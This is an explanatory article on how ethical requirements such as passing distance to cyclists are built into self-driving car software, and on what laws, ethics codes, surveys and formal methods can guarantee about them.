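# How ethical constraints are built into self-driving cars, and what each level of the software can guarantee

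## What is an ethical constraint in a self-driving car, and where in the software can it sit?

In a self-driving car, software does the steering, accelerating and braking. Some models need a person in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over when necessary. Others, such as Waymo's robotaxis, carry passengers with nobody driving. In both kinds, the software constantly makes small choices, such as how much room to leave a pedestrian or how closely to follow the vehicle in front, and each choice can shift a little risk from one person to another.

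An ethical constraint is a requirement on the car's behaviour that comes from what the people who build and use it owe to others, such as a limit on the risk the car may impose on other people. A requirement that the car must not drive close to cyclists in order to keep the ride smooth is also an ethical constraint, although the requirement to keep the ride smooth is not.

Much of the public discussion has concerned unavoidable crashes in which the car must either hit a child or kill its own passenger. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, objected that such stories assume two options and certain outcomes. A real car might be 90% confident that a pedestrian is on the pavement ahead, put the chance that she runs out at 70%, and be 98% certain that its blind spot is clear. Goodall's own examples are more ordinary. One comes from a patent for a car that,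 when driving between a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, shifts towards the small car to reduce the total expected harm. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would then have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, without either group having been asked.

### The cyclist ahead

Suppose a self-driving car is behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with oncoming traffic. It can stay behind, wait for a gap and pass with plenty of room, or squeeze between the cyclist and the oncoming cars. A crash is avoidable. Waiting delays the passenger, while a close pass puts risk on the cyclist, who gains nothing from it, and some on the oncoming driver. A car following closely for a long time is also stressful for the cyclist.

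*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on automated driving about a version of this case. A passenger is due at an important meeting, the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, and a double yellow line forbids crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty. The interviewers asked what would happen next, and some experts volunteered what should happen. Only one, the sole specialist in law, said the car should stay behind. Several thought it should cross the line, because holding up traffic also creates risks and frustration. But one of the experts who found overtaking acceptable did so because the opposite lane was empty, a reason that would not apply with oncoming traffic, so the support for overtaking is weaker than it looks. About five others expected the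 human driver to lose patience and take over, which cannot happen in a car without a driver.

If the software misjudges a close pass of a cyclist, the error repeats wherever the fleet drives, whereas a human driver's misjudgement affects a single pass. Himmelreich (2018) writes in *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* that "Algorithms become policy." If one close pass has a 1-in-100,000 chance of hitting the cyclist, a fleet that makes 10,000 such passes a day will hit someone about every ten days.

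### From the sensors to the brakes

The traditional design splits the driving task into modules that run one after another. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) describe the usual sequence in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, and the cyclist example illustrates it.

Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect raw data, and a localisation module works out where the car is on its map. Perception then turns the data into objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 15 km/h. A requirement can enter at this stage, for instance as a rule that the software treats an ambiguous object as a cyclist until it has better evidence. Some perception methods output a set of possible labels instead of one, designed to contain the true label at a confidence level the developer chooses.

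Prediction forecasts where the cyclist and the oncoming cars will be over the next several seconds. Its ethical content lies in the assumptions the developer allows. A narrow pass looks safe if the forecast has the cyclist holding a straight line, but not if it accounts for a swerve around a pothole.

Planning comes next, often in two steps. A behaviour planner picks the manoeuvre, such as "follow" or "overtake", and a motion planner computes the trajectory, which is the path and the speed at each point along it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys ways to put requirements into both. In one system, the behaviour planner looks up the traffic rules for the scene and removes forbidden manoeuvres, such as "overtake" in a no-passing zone. In the motion planner, a requirement can be an inequality, such as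 a minimum distance to a cyclist, or a penalty that grows as the car gets closer to the cyclist.

Control, the last module, converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. By this stage the software has already chosen whether to wait or pass, and the limits mostly concern what the vehicle can physically do.

A requirement in one module depends on all the modules before it. If the planner keeps 1.5 metres from a cyclist, but perception has placed the cyclist half a metre too far to the right, the car passes at one metre while the planner's record shows full compliance. *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists this compounding of errors and the loss of information between modules as known weaknesses of modular systems.

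The alternative is an end-to-end system, a single neural network that maps sensor data to a trajectory or directly to steering and acceleration. Tesla moved its driver-assistance system to this design in 2024, removing thousands of lines of hand-written rules. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the network first learns to imitate competent human drivers, then practises rare and dangerous situations by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a numerical reward marks good outcomes. Such a network need not contain any line of code, or any single number, that represents the distance to the cyclist. Developers can still apply an ethical requirement through the choice of human driving to imitate, through the reward, or through a check outside the network on its output.

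Waymo, which competes with Tesla, argues for a check outside the driving software. Its software chief told Axios, in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that even the best AI models "still hallucinate" and that a car on the road has no reload button. Waymo (2026) describes a separate onboard system, a type of runtime monitor, that checks every trajectory the driving software proposes. The monitor also uses AI, so being separate doesn't by itself prove that the trajectories it allows are safe.

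### Hard constraints and costs

Wherever a requirement sits in the software, it can be expressed mathematically as a hard constraint or a cost. A hard constraint is a condition that every chosen action must meet, so the planner discards any action that breaks it. A cost is a number that the planner is designed to keep low but may let rise to improve other numbers.

A small calculation shows the difference. Goodall reproduces a table from a Google patent that multiplies the magnitude of each bad event by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian has a magnitude of 100,000, and colliding with an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000. The table below uses those two magnitudes, with the pedestrian's applied to the cyclist. The probabilities and the penalty for delay are illustrative.

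| | Stay behind | Pass closely |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the cyclist | 100,000 × 0.0001% = 0.1 | 100,000 × 0.001% = 1 |
| Risk from oncoming traffic | 0 | 20,000 × 0.005% = 1 |
| Delay, at 0.2 per second | 17 s × 0.2 = 3.4 | 0 |
| Total cost | 3.5 | 2 |

A planner that minimises total cost passes, because 2 is less than 3.5. If a hard constraint limits the risk to the cyclist to 0.5, the planner can no longer choose to pass, and the car stays behind.

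Giving the cyclist more weight raises the expected delay at which the car squeezes past, whereas the hard constraint forbids the pass however long the delay. With the current weights, the planner passes once the expected delay exceeds 9.5 seconds. If the developer multiplies the cyclist's risk by ten, the threshold rises to 50 seconds, but the expected delay can still exceed that behind a slow enough cyclist on a long enough road.

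The two methods give different results in this example only if time is given a high value. Goodall cites US Department of Transportation values of $13.30 for an hour of a person's travel time and $9.4 million for preventing a death. At those rates, 17 seconds are worth about six cents, the same as a 1-in-150-million chance of a death, so a cost-minimising planner would almost certainly stay behind the cyclist too. Using costs therefore need not produce reckless driving, but it makes the cyclist's protection depend on a value that somebody at the company sets, and that a later adjustment for livelier driving can change without anyone thinking about cyclists.

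Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, tested how well developers use each form. Seven experts in planning and robotics had to make a simulated car obey a set of moral requirements. One requirement allowed the car to drive fast near light pedestrian traffic, or at normal speed near heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average. When the experts stated the requirements as a separate constraint, every resulting policy met them and was as fast as they allowed. When they adjusted the car's reward instead, most of the policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow, and the work took an average of 45 minutes, compared with 24 for the constraint. Seven people is a small sample, but rewards are easy to misjudge in this way.

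Constraints reduce task performance, a loss that Svegliato and colleagues call the "price of morality". In their simulated city, a ban on exceeding the speed limit increased driving time by 15 to 20%. A constraint that ignores probability can also produce odd behaviour. Goodall describes a car programmed to avoid pedestrians and cyclists first, other vehicles second and objects third. If it were about to collide with another vehicle, it might accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping, even though braking would make the crash slower and much less severe. A limit on risk, as in the table, largely avoids this problem because it already takes probability into account.

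Several constraints together may also leave the car with no permitted action. Engineers then often use a "soft constraint", which *Autonomes Fahren* (Maurer, Gerdes and colleagues, 2015) describes as one that normally holds but that the software replaces with a very large penalty when no action satisfies every constraint. This means the car can always find an action. A rulebook, which ranks the rules by priority, is another solution. A regulator told that a car has a "constraint" on passing distance should ask whether it is soft, because the car can break a soft constraint.

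### Requirements written down and requirements learned

In a top-down approach, people write the content of the requirement in advance, as a rule, a limit or a weight. In a bottom-up approach, the software extracts it from data, such as recorded human driving or people's judgments about which of two manoeuvres is better.

People can inspect and argue about written requirements, but the requirements are hard to write. "Give the cyclist enough room" has to become a number, and the right number varies with speed, wind and the state of the road. Good drivers adjust their distance without being able to state a formula. A network can learn to do the same by imitating them, but it also copies their faults. Himmelreich cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and the black pedestrians waited a third longer. A network that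 imitated those drivers faithfully would reproduce this pattern, even though no engineer had written it into the software.

This distinction is independent of the one between constraints and costs. One method that Svegliato and colleagues tried allows the car only the actions that a chosen moral exemplar took in the same situation, which makes it a hard constraint with bottom-up content. Reinforcement learning usually combines the two the opposite way, with a person writing the reward and the network learning through practice which driving produces a high reward.

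### What a guarantee lets anyone conclude

A guarantee specifies how the car will behave, under what assumptions, and with what kind of support. The strongest kind is a proof. Manas and colleagues describe how researchers wrote traffic rules in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and verified rules such as keeping a safe distance. For the cyclist, a theorem might be that if the sensors are accurate to 10 centimetres and the cyclist never swerves by more than half a metre, the car will not touch the cyclist. The regulator then doesn't need to test every possible pass and can instead ask how often cyclists swerve further than that. A passenger can conclude only that a crash of this type would mean an assumption had failed, not that the car cannot crash.

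A bound on an average is weaker. Svegliato and colleagues give an example in which the expected total penalty for neglected duties must stay below a tolerance. This expectation is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities in the developer's model. An average of one violation per trip could mean one violation on every trip, or 99 trips with none and one trip with 100. A regulator concerned with the total harm a fleet does can use such a bound if the model's probabilities are right, but it does not guarantee a cyclist's safety on any particular trip.

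Statistical evidence comes from what cars did on the road or in simulation. Waymo's vehicles have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver, according to Axios. If a fleet drove that far without a single event of a given kind, the true rate of such events would be below about 1.5 per 100 million miles, with 95% confidence. A great advantage of this method is that it needs no model of how cyclists behave. However, it assumes that future driving will resemble past driving and that the software has not changed in ways that affect the rate. Crash counts are also weak evidence that a car obeys an ethical constraint, because it could pass cyclists far too closely thousands of times before hitting one.

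Last, a system may give a traceable reason for a decision without setting any bound on what the car does. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, simulated the cyclist case with a supervisor that scores each moment from 0 to 1 on behalf of the driver, the cyclist and the road authority. Without the supervisor, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the driver's score fell below the threshold of 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, the planner looked for a new path, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached its goal after 18 seconds. The cyclist's and the road authority's scores both dipped during the pass, but the car continued overtaking. An investigator could read from the log exactly why the car pulled out, and a developer could change the threshold,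 but nobody could infer from the log how close the car might come to a cyclist next time. The researchers also leave open how a planner should choose when the three scores conflict.

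## What do laws, ethics codes and the public ask of the car?

In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German transport minister published twenty rules for automated driving. Germany wrote several of them into its road traffic law in 2021, the European Union followed with similar clauses in 2022, and in June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. Some of these texts are binding on manufacturers and others are only advisory. They all use words like "priority", "appropriate" and "unreasonable", and a developer has to turn each into a number, a ranking or a test before the software can use it.

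### People before property, and no ranking of people

The German commission's seventh rule requires developers to program the car so that, when it can no longer avoid a dangerous situation, it accepts damage to property or animals if that prevents injury to a person. The 2021 law differs slightly in that it requires an accident-avoidance system that weighs the importance of the threatened interests, with human life highest. This leaves some room for judgment when the choice is between a minor injury and enormous damage to property.

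This requirement is easy to write as a ranking that compares harm to people first and uses damage to property only to break ties. But such a ranking, like the ranked list that Goodall describes, ignores how small a risk is. A car that followed it would scrape a row of parked vehicles to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of touching a pedestrian. Someone has to choose the level below which a risk to a person no longer counts as a dangerous situation, because neither the rule nor the statute gives one.

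The ninth rule forbids distinguishing between possible victims by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental condition. The 2021 law repeats the ban, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of driverless vehicles in the EU, has nearly the same clause. In both laws, the ban applies when the car cannot avoid endangering one human life or another. The ban doesn't stop the car from slowing down more for a child on the pavement than for an adult, and the EU regulation separately states that the car's avoidance strategy should account for road users' vulnerability.

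The line between vulnerability and personal characteristics is not always clear. The philosopher Patrick Lin has discussed a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet reduces the expected injury, but it penalises the person who took care. A helmet is arguably not a personal characteristic, but frailty is. Because frailty increases with age, an injury model that includes the victim's age would reintroduce the forbidden weighting as a medical estimate.

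Testers can check the ban fairly directly by running the same simulated emergency twice, replacing a young man with an old one of the same size, position and speed, and seeing whether the car's trajectory changes. With a modular planner, an inspector can also check whether age or sex is among the inputs. A network that works from camera images has no list of such inputs to inspect, so the evidence is statistical and covers only the scenes tested. Equal treatment by the planner also does little to protect a child whom the perception module detects half a second later than it would detect an adult.

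The commission found it harder to decide whether software may take the number of people into account, and acknowledged that its members had not fully settled the matter. Its ninth rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The commission reasoned that such programming could be acceptable if it lowered every road user's risk to the same extent. But it may well lower the risk less for cyclists than for people in cars. A cyclist usually rides alone, while a car can hold four or five people, so software that protects the larger group would tend to favour the people in the car.

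### How safe, and for whom?

Under the commission's second rule, a government may license automated cars only if they are expected to do less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a "positive balance of risks". Similarly, the EU regulation defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. A footnote gives a suggested figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, but a manufacturer may use another measure if it can justify the choice.

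The figure can be measured, but verifying it takes a long time. A fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the figure. EU law has allowed only 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepared to lift that limit, but only for automated valet parking. If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, they would need about five and a half years to reach 30 million hours. The evidence before approval therefore has to come mainly from simulation, test tracks and less serious events used as proxies for deaths.

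An overall level of risk also doesn't show who bears it. Suppose that human drivers on certain roads kill four car occupants and one cyclist a year, and that automated cars would kill one occupant and two cyclists. Total deaths would fall from five to three, but cyclist deaths would double. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a further condition that helps somewhat by requiring the manufacturer to make the comparison for each safety-relevant scenario as well as overall. The manufacturer could then need separate figures for passing a cyclist, but those figures can still combine the risks to the cyclist and to the people in the car into one total.

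An expert group that advised the European Commission went further in 2020. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, makes twenty recommendations. The first includes the condition that automated cars should not put pedestrians, cyclists or any other group of road users at more risk than conventional driving does. The fifth is that developers should reduce existing inequalities by having the car adapt to vulnerable road users rather than the reverse.

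An analyst can measure both for a fleet by dividing the harm a group suffers by the distance it travels, then comparing the result with the figure for human driving. However, good data on how far people cycle are scarce, and a planner cannot use the ratio to decide whether to make a particular pass. That decision requires an estimate of each person's risk on each possible trajectory. Researchers in Munich later built such estimates into a planner based on the recommendations.

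The recommendations are not legally binding. The closest binding rule is a clause in the European Commission's 2022 regulation, which says the car must not prioritize protecting people inside it over protecting people outside. A developer could test this by comparing the weights on the two groups in the planner's cost function, or by checking in simulation how much risk the car shifts from its passenger to a cyclist. A car that put its own passengers second would not break the clause.

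### The global rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the same rules for self-driving cars under two treaties (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Members of the 1958 treaty recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer can sell a car approved by one member in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no mutual recognition.

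The two versions take effect differently. According to a United Nations notice (2026), members of the 1958 treaty have six months from 30 July 2026 to object to their version, Regulation No. 185. It enters into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other version, document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, as the Global Technical Regulation. It has no effect on manufacturers until a country adopts it into its own law. A country that finds it cannot do so must explain why in writing, according to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

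The central document under these rules is a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also run an audited safety management system, monitor its cars after they go on sale, report safety-relevant events to the authorities, and fit each car with a device that stores data about the automated driving. Sidley notes that the draft set no quantitative performance limits. According to the meeting record in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said in March that the texts rely more on these processes than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

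An auditor can check whether a company has such processes, but it is much harder to check whether they make the car treat people fairly. A safety case could include a limit on the risk to cyclists, with evidence that the car stays within it, or it could cover only total crashes.

The rules do set a general standard, which Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* summarises as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and posing no unreasonable risk. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the draft did not define this driver or explain how a company would show that its car is as safe. It also objected to a clause that the car's driving "shall not cause collisions", because sensors can be blocked and other people behave unpredictably.

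The first objection is right about the text. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* records a proposal for official guidance that would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the standard, without presuming any method better than another. Two companies could then choose different model drivers, one who waits behind the cyclist and one who passes. The objection about collisions is weaker. A car that has stopped in its lane does not cause the crash when a cyclist rides into it, so a ban on causing collisions is less strict than a ban on having them. Measuring compliance with the ban requires a precise definition of fault, which Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe distances and right of way, is meant to provide.

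Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same model driver. Ministers must publish a statement of safety principles designed to make authorised cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer as a result. The Law Commissions, the official bodies that prepared the reform, had consulted on three possible standards, which the Scottish Law Commission lists as safer than the average human driver, as safe as a competent and careful one, and as safe as a driver who does not cause an at-fault accident. A car could be safer than the average driver and still drive worse than most sober adults, because the average includes people who drive drunk, tired or distracted.

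The Commissions also discussed whether the standard should cover how risk is distributed between groups and whether it had to be measurable. The Act leaves the detail to the principles. The government asked for evidence on their content in June 2025 and planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

### Traffic rules, and when they conflict

Traffic rules seem the easiest requirement to measure. German law, for example, requires a driver who overtakes a cyclist to leave at least 1.5 metres in towns and 2 metres elsewhere. GlobalAutoRegs' *Innovation and Application of Testing Methodology on Traffic Rule Compliance* describes a testing method from Chinese engineers that divides driving into 12 core tasks with 398 evaluation criteria. Testers apply these criteria in simulation, on closed sites and on public roads.

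But many traffic rules, such as a duty to drive with due care, call for judgment, and rules can conflict. A car may be forbidden to cross a solid centre line but unable to overtake at the minimum passing distance without crossing it. The draft UN text, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes it, requires the car to comply with traffic rules "in accordance with the application of relevant law" where it operates. The clause does not rank the rules, so what the car must do depends on how each country applies its own law. The Alliance argued that US regulators could not use the clause as an objective standard, because states and cities write the rules and often leave them open to discretion.

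National laws treat the solid line quite differently. Under Germany's 2021 law, a car that can continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal-risk state, normally by stopping. The car then proposes manoeuvres to a human technical supervisor, who decides whether to approve one. A tester can check every step of this procedure. The procedure would rarely apply to a car behind a slow cyclist, because the car can legally continue at the cyclist's speed.

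Under Britain's Highway Code, a driver may cross a solid white line to overtake a cyclist travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. A cyclist at 15 km/h is just under that limit and one at 17 km/h is over it, so a speed estimate that is off by 2 km/h can give the wrong answer about whether the manoeuvre is legal. The 2024 Act allows for this uncertainty by counting a car as travelling legally if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Developers can work with a probability, but someone still has to decide what level of risk is acceptable.

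In its fourth recommendation, the EU expert group says policymakers should consider whether to change a traffic rule, let the car break it, or have the car hand the decision to a human when strict compliance would make a crash more likely or more serious. The last option is unavailable when the passenger cannot drive and no remote supervisor is connected.

The car in the cyclist example may also have a duty not to hold up traffic. The EU regulation requires developers to adapt the car's behaviour to its surroundings, for instance by avoiding disruption to the flow of traffic, and the draft UN regulation includes a requirement about unreasonable disruption. A British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that normal interactions, such as waiting to turn across traffic, do not violate the UN requirement even though other drivers have to adjust their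 speed. By the same reasoning, following a cyclist until there is a safe gap would be acceptable. Without that clarification, a developer could read the requirement as a reason for the car to squeeze past the cyclist.

### What inspectors check and what the car records

Under the EU regulation, the manufacturer supplies most of the evidence. Ciuffo and colleagues describe an assessment in which the approval authority spot-checks whether the safety argument is understandable, logical and reflected in the car's functions. The authority also runs its own track tests and observes the car in real traffic. Their guidance on these tests adds nothing on critical traffic scenarios, the part of the regulation that bans weighing personal characteristics and requires protection of people outside the car. An authority that wanted to test compliance with those clauses would have to devise a method or find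 one elsewhere.

The European Commission's 2022 regulation does not require a car to record how closely it passes cyclists. The events it must log include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, and the start and end of an intentional lane crossing. But the car has to store a lane crossing only if it happened within 30 seconds before certain other events, such as a collision or the start of an emergency manoeuvre. If a car crosses the centre line, passes a cyclist at 70 centimetres and drives on with no such event, the regulation requires no record. For the events that the car does log, the required entries include the reason, time, position and software version, but not the distance to anyone nearby. These records help investigators after a crash, but a regulator who wants to know how closely a fleet normally passes cyclists would have to demand other data.

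### What people say they want

The best-known surveys are about rare crashes in which someone has to die. For *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 US participants in total, recruited through a site where people do small tasks for pay. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In a later survey, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

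Another survey asked participants to imagine riding with a family member and to rate from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. The researchers called this a social dilemma, because people want others to drive cars that would sacrifice their passengers but prefer a protective car for themselves. In a further survey, the median likelihood of buying was 21 if the government required cars to sacrifice passengers in this way, and 59 without regulation.

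The six surveys had consistent results, but respondents were imagining buying cars that did not exist in 2015. A robotaxi passenger doesn't buy the car and, having never seen the planner's settings, chooses mostly on price, waiting time and general trust in the company. The results are better evidence of how people reason about fairness than of how many cars a regulation would keep off the road.

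*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions by players of the Moral Machine, an online game, in 233 countries and territories. Each session showed 13 unavoidable crashes, and players chose between two outcomes for each. The victims varied in species, number, age, sex, fitness, social status and other features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected whom players saved. Players most strongly preferred to save people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared young characters 49 percentage points more often than old ones.

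The first of these preferences agrees with the German commission's seventh rule. The preference for the young contradicts the ninth, and was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The researchers argued that policymakers should know where their rules will meet resistance, but did not propose that cars should follow the majority.

Critics doubt that the game measured considered preferences. Its players were volunteers, disproportionately young, male and educated, and every scenario forced them to choose a victim. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles*, also let participants choose to treat the two sides equally, and most did so for features such as age and sex. The German and EU rules require such equal treatment, so the public may be closer to the law than the original results suggest.

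Jaques (2019), in *Why the Moral Machine Is a Monster*, objects that players of the game judge single acts, whereas a manufacturer programs a policy. A player may choose once to spare a doctor over a homeless person without considering what it would be like to live among cars that always did so. Her objection holds even if the players are a perfectly representative sample.

### Trolley problems or everyday risk?

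These surveys are versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Goodall and Himmelreich objected that real driving is mostly uncertain and mundane. *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) adds two differences. The bystander has seconds to decide, whereas a manufacturer has years and many advisers. The manufacturer also has legal and moral responsibility for the result, whereas the bystander has no prior responsibility. The thought experiment excludes questions of responsibility, so an answer to it leaves out much of what a regulator needs to know.

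In *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, Keeling (2020) defends the thought experiments. Simplified cases can help show which considerations matter morally, and engineers also need to know this when they weigh risks. When everything else is equal, for example, it is easier to think about whether a person's age should count.

The two sides are closer when we look at many trips together, because small driving habits then determine which group gets hurt, as with Goodall's car that shifts towards the smaller vehicle beside it. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan made the same point in 2019 about bull bars, the metal bars on the front of some large vehicles, which protect the vehicle but make a collision worse for a pedestrian.

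Bonnefon also chaired the EU expert group, whose sixth recommendation follows this reasoning. The group doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash. It proposed that the car's behaviour can count as ethical if it results from the same continuous risk management that the car applies in ordinary driving, with the aims of improving safety and making protection more equal. A dilemma is then an extreme case of the calculation the car already makes when it decides how much room to give a cyclist. This approach is much easier to engineer, because developers can test the calculation on millions of ordinary passes instead of waiting for a crash that may never occur. However, it does not specify how much weight the cyclist's risk should have.

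### Owner, manufacturer or legislature

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) proposed in *The Ethical Knob* that the passenger should set that weight. The knob would run from altruistic through impartial to egoistic, and the car would use the setting when comparing the passenger's life with the lives of others. They argue that this would return moral and legal responsibility to the user. A driver who swerves to save her own life can often plead necessity, but that defence is weaker for a programmer who made the same choice in advance for thousands of strangers. In a small reader poll by the website Robohub in 2014, 44% wanted the passenger to decide in such a case, 33% chose lawmakers, and 12% chose manufacturers or designers.

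Gogoll and Müller (2017) reply in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting* that personal settings would leave everyone worse off. Suppose, for illustration, that each person's risk of death is 2 in a million when all cars are impartial. An owner who alone switches to the egoistic setting lowers their own risk to 1 in a million. If all other cars are egoistic, an owner's risk is 4 in a million with the impartial setting and 3 with the egoistic one. Each owner is therefore safer with the egoistic setting whatever the others do, so without a common rule all choose it and face a risk of 3 in a million instead of 2.

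This argument assumes that the people at risk also own cars with ethical settings. Cyclists and pedestrians don't, so they gain nothing when drivers choose selfish settings and cannot respond by doing the same. The game between drivers therefore understates the case against letting owners choose when cyclists and pedestrians are at risk.

Manufacturers have had little success in claiming the right to decide whom the car protects. In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz safety manager told the magazine *Car and Driver* that the company's cars would save the people inside. After the public reaction, its parent company, Daimler, stated that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh human lives. The 2022 EU regulation now rules out the egoistic setting, which favors the occupants, in the vehicles it covers, whoever chooses it.

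Legislatures have settled less than this may suggest. Under the same regulation, the manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, including the number used to decide whether the system is safe enough. Owners also already have a control that affects everyday risk. Since late 2025, Tesla drivers have been able to select a profile called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the next most aggressive profile. The debate about the ethical knob has hardly addressed this setting, though it can affect cyclists even when no one dies.

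## How are ethical requirements written as fixed rules, and what happens when rules conflict?

Once a legislature or a company has decided how a car must treat other people, engineers have to write those requirements in a form that a planner can use. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed matching two traditions in moral philosophy to two parts of an optimisation problem. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, and a cost function adds up the results of a trajectory. Deontologists hold that some duties apply whatever the results, just as a hard constraint applies whatever the value of the cost function.

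### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

The controller that Gerdes and Thornton start from keeps the car in the middle of its lane by making this number as small as possible:

J = C₁ × Σ e(i)² + C₂ × Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the predicted distance from the middle of the lane at moment i, and δ(j) is the steering angle at moment j. The first sum grows when the car strays from the middle, and the second grows when the steering is jerky. If a developer raises C₂, the car steers more gently but drifts a little.

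Gerdes and Thornton make avoiding collisions a constraint because they see two problems with giving collisions an enormous weight in the same sum instead. When one weight is orders of magnitude larger than the rest, the optimisation can become numerically unstable and produce abrupt or extreme commands. Treating a collision with a pedestrian as a million times worse than a turn of the wheel also misstates the duty, which is to avoid the pedestrian however sharply the car has to steer.

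They then simulated a car on a two-lane road with a shoulder and an obstacle blocking its lane. The car can stop, pass on the left through the oncoming lane, or pass on the right over the shoulder. If both lane boundaries are hard constraints, the car stops and stays there, making the obstacle longer for everyone behind. If crossing the centre line carries a low penalty, as it might in a passing zone, the car passes on the left, but only when nobody is coming, because it is also constrained not to hit other vehicles. Where the driver's view ahead is too short for that, the developer can keep the centre-line penalty high and lower the penalty for crossing onto the shoulder, so the car passes on the right.

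The car and the obstacle are the same each time, and only the treatment of two painted lines differs. In the Stanford thesis *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, Thornton later tested such design choices with a real car on an obstructed road with a double yellow line. These tests show that the weights control the manoeuvre, but not how to choose them.

Gerdes and Thornton suggest treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic law as a cost, because people already weigh traffic law against other goals. Drivers cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked van, and few expect a ticket for going slightly too fast. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely, which many never did. Google later programmed its cars to exceed the speed limit where that was safer.

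### When no action is allowed

The more constraints a developer adds, the more likely the car is to meet a situation in which every available action breaks at least one of them. Suppose a car 1.9 metres wide comes up behind a cyclist in a lane 3.5 metres wide, and the cyclist's outer edge is 1.1 metres from the kerb. If the car stays in its lane, it can leave at most half a metre when it passes. To leave the 1.5 metres that German law requires in towns, it must go one metre over the centre line. Now suppose the line is solid and the developer has set three hard constraints: leave 1.5 metres when passing, never cross a solid line, and never hold up traffic by driving below 30 km/h. If the cyclist is riding at 15 km/h, the car can neither pass nor stay behind without breaking a constraint.

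*SanDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) tests for this problem to filter manoeuvres that a language model suggests. The test uses a reachable set, which here means all the positions and speeds the car could still reach without hitting anything or breaking a rule. The exact set is generally impossible to compute, so the program computes a slightly larger one. If this larger set becomes empty at any point in the next few seconds, no compliant action exists, but a non-empty set does not quite prove that a compliant trajectory exists.

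The car still has to do something when no option satisfies every rule. Gerdes and Thornton use soft constraints, which can be relaxed by an amount s, called a slack variable. Instead of requiring a distance of at least 1.5 metres, the developer requires at least 1.5 − s metres and adds W × s to the cost function that the planner minimises, where W is a weight. If W is large enough, the planner keeps s at zero whenever it can, and otherwise makes it as small as possible.

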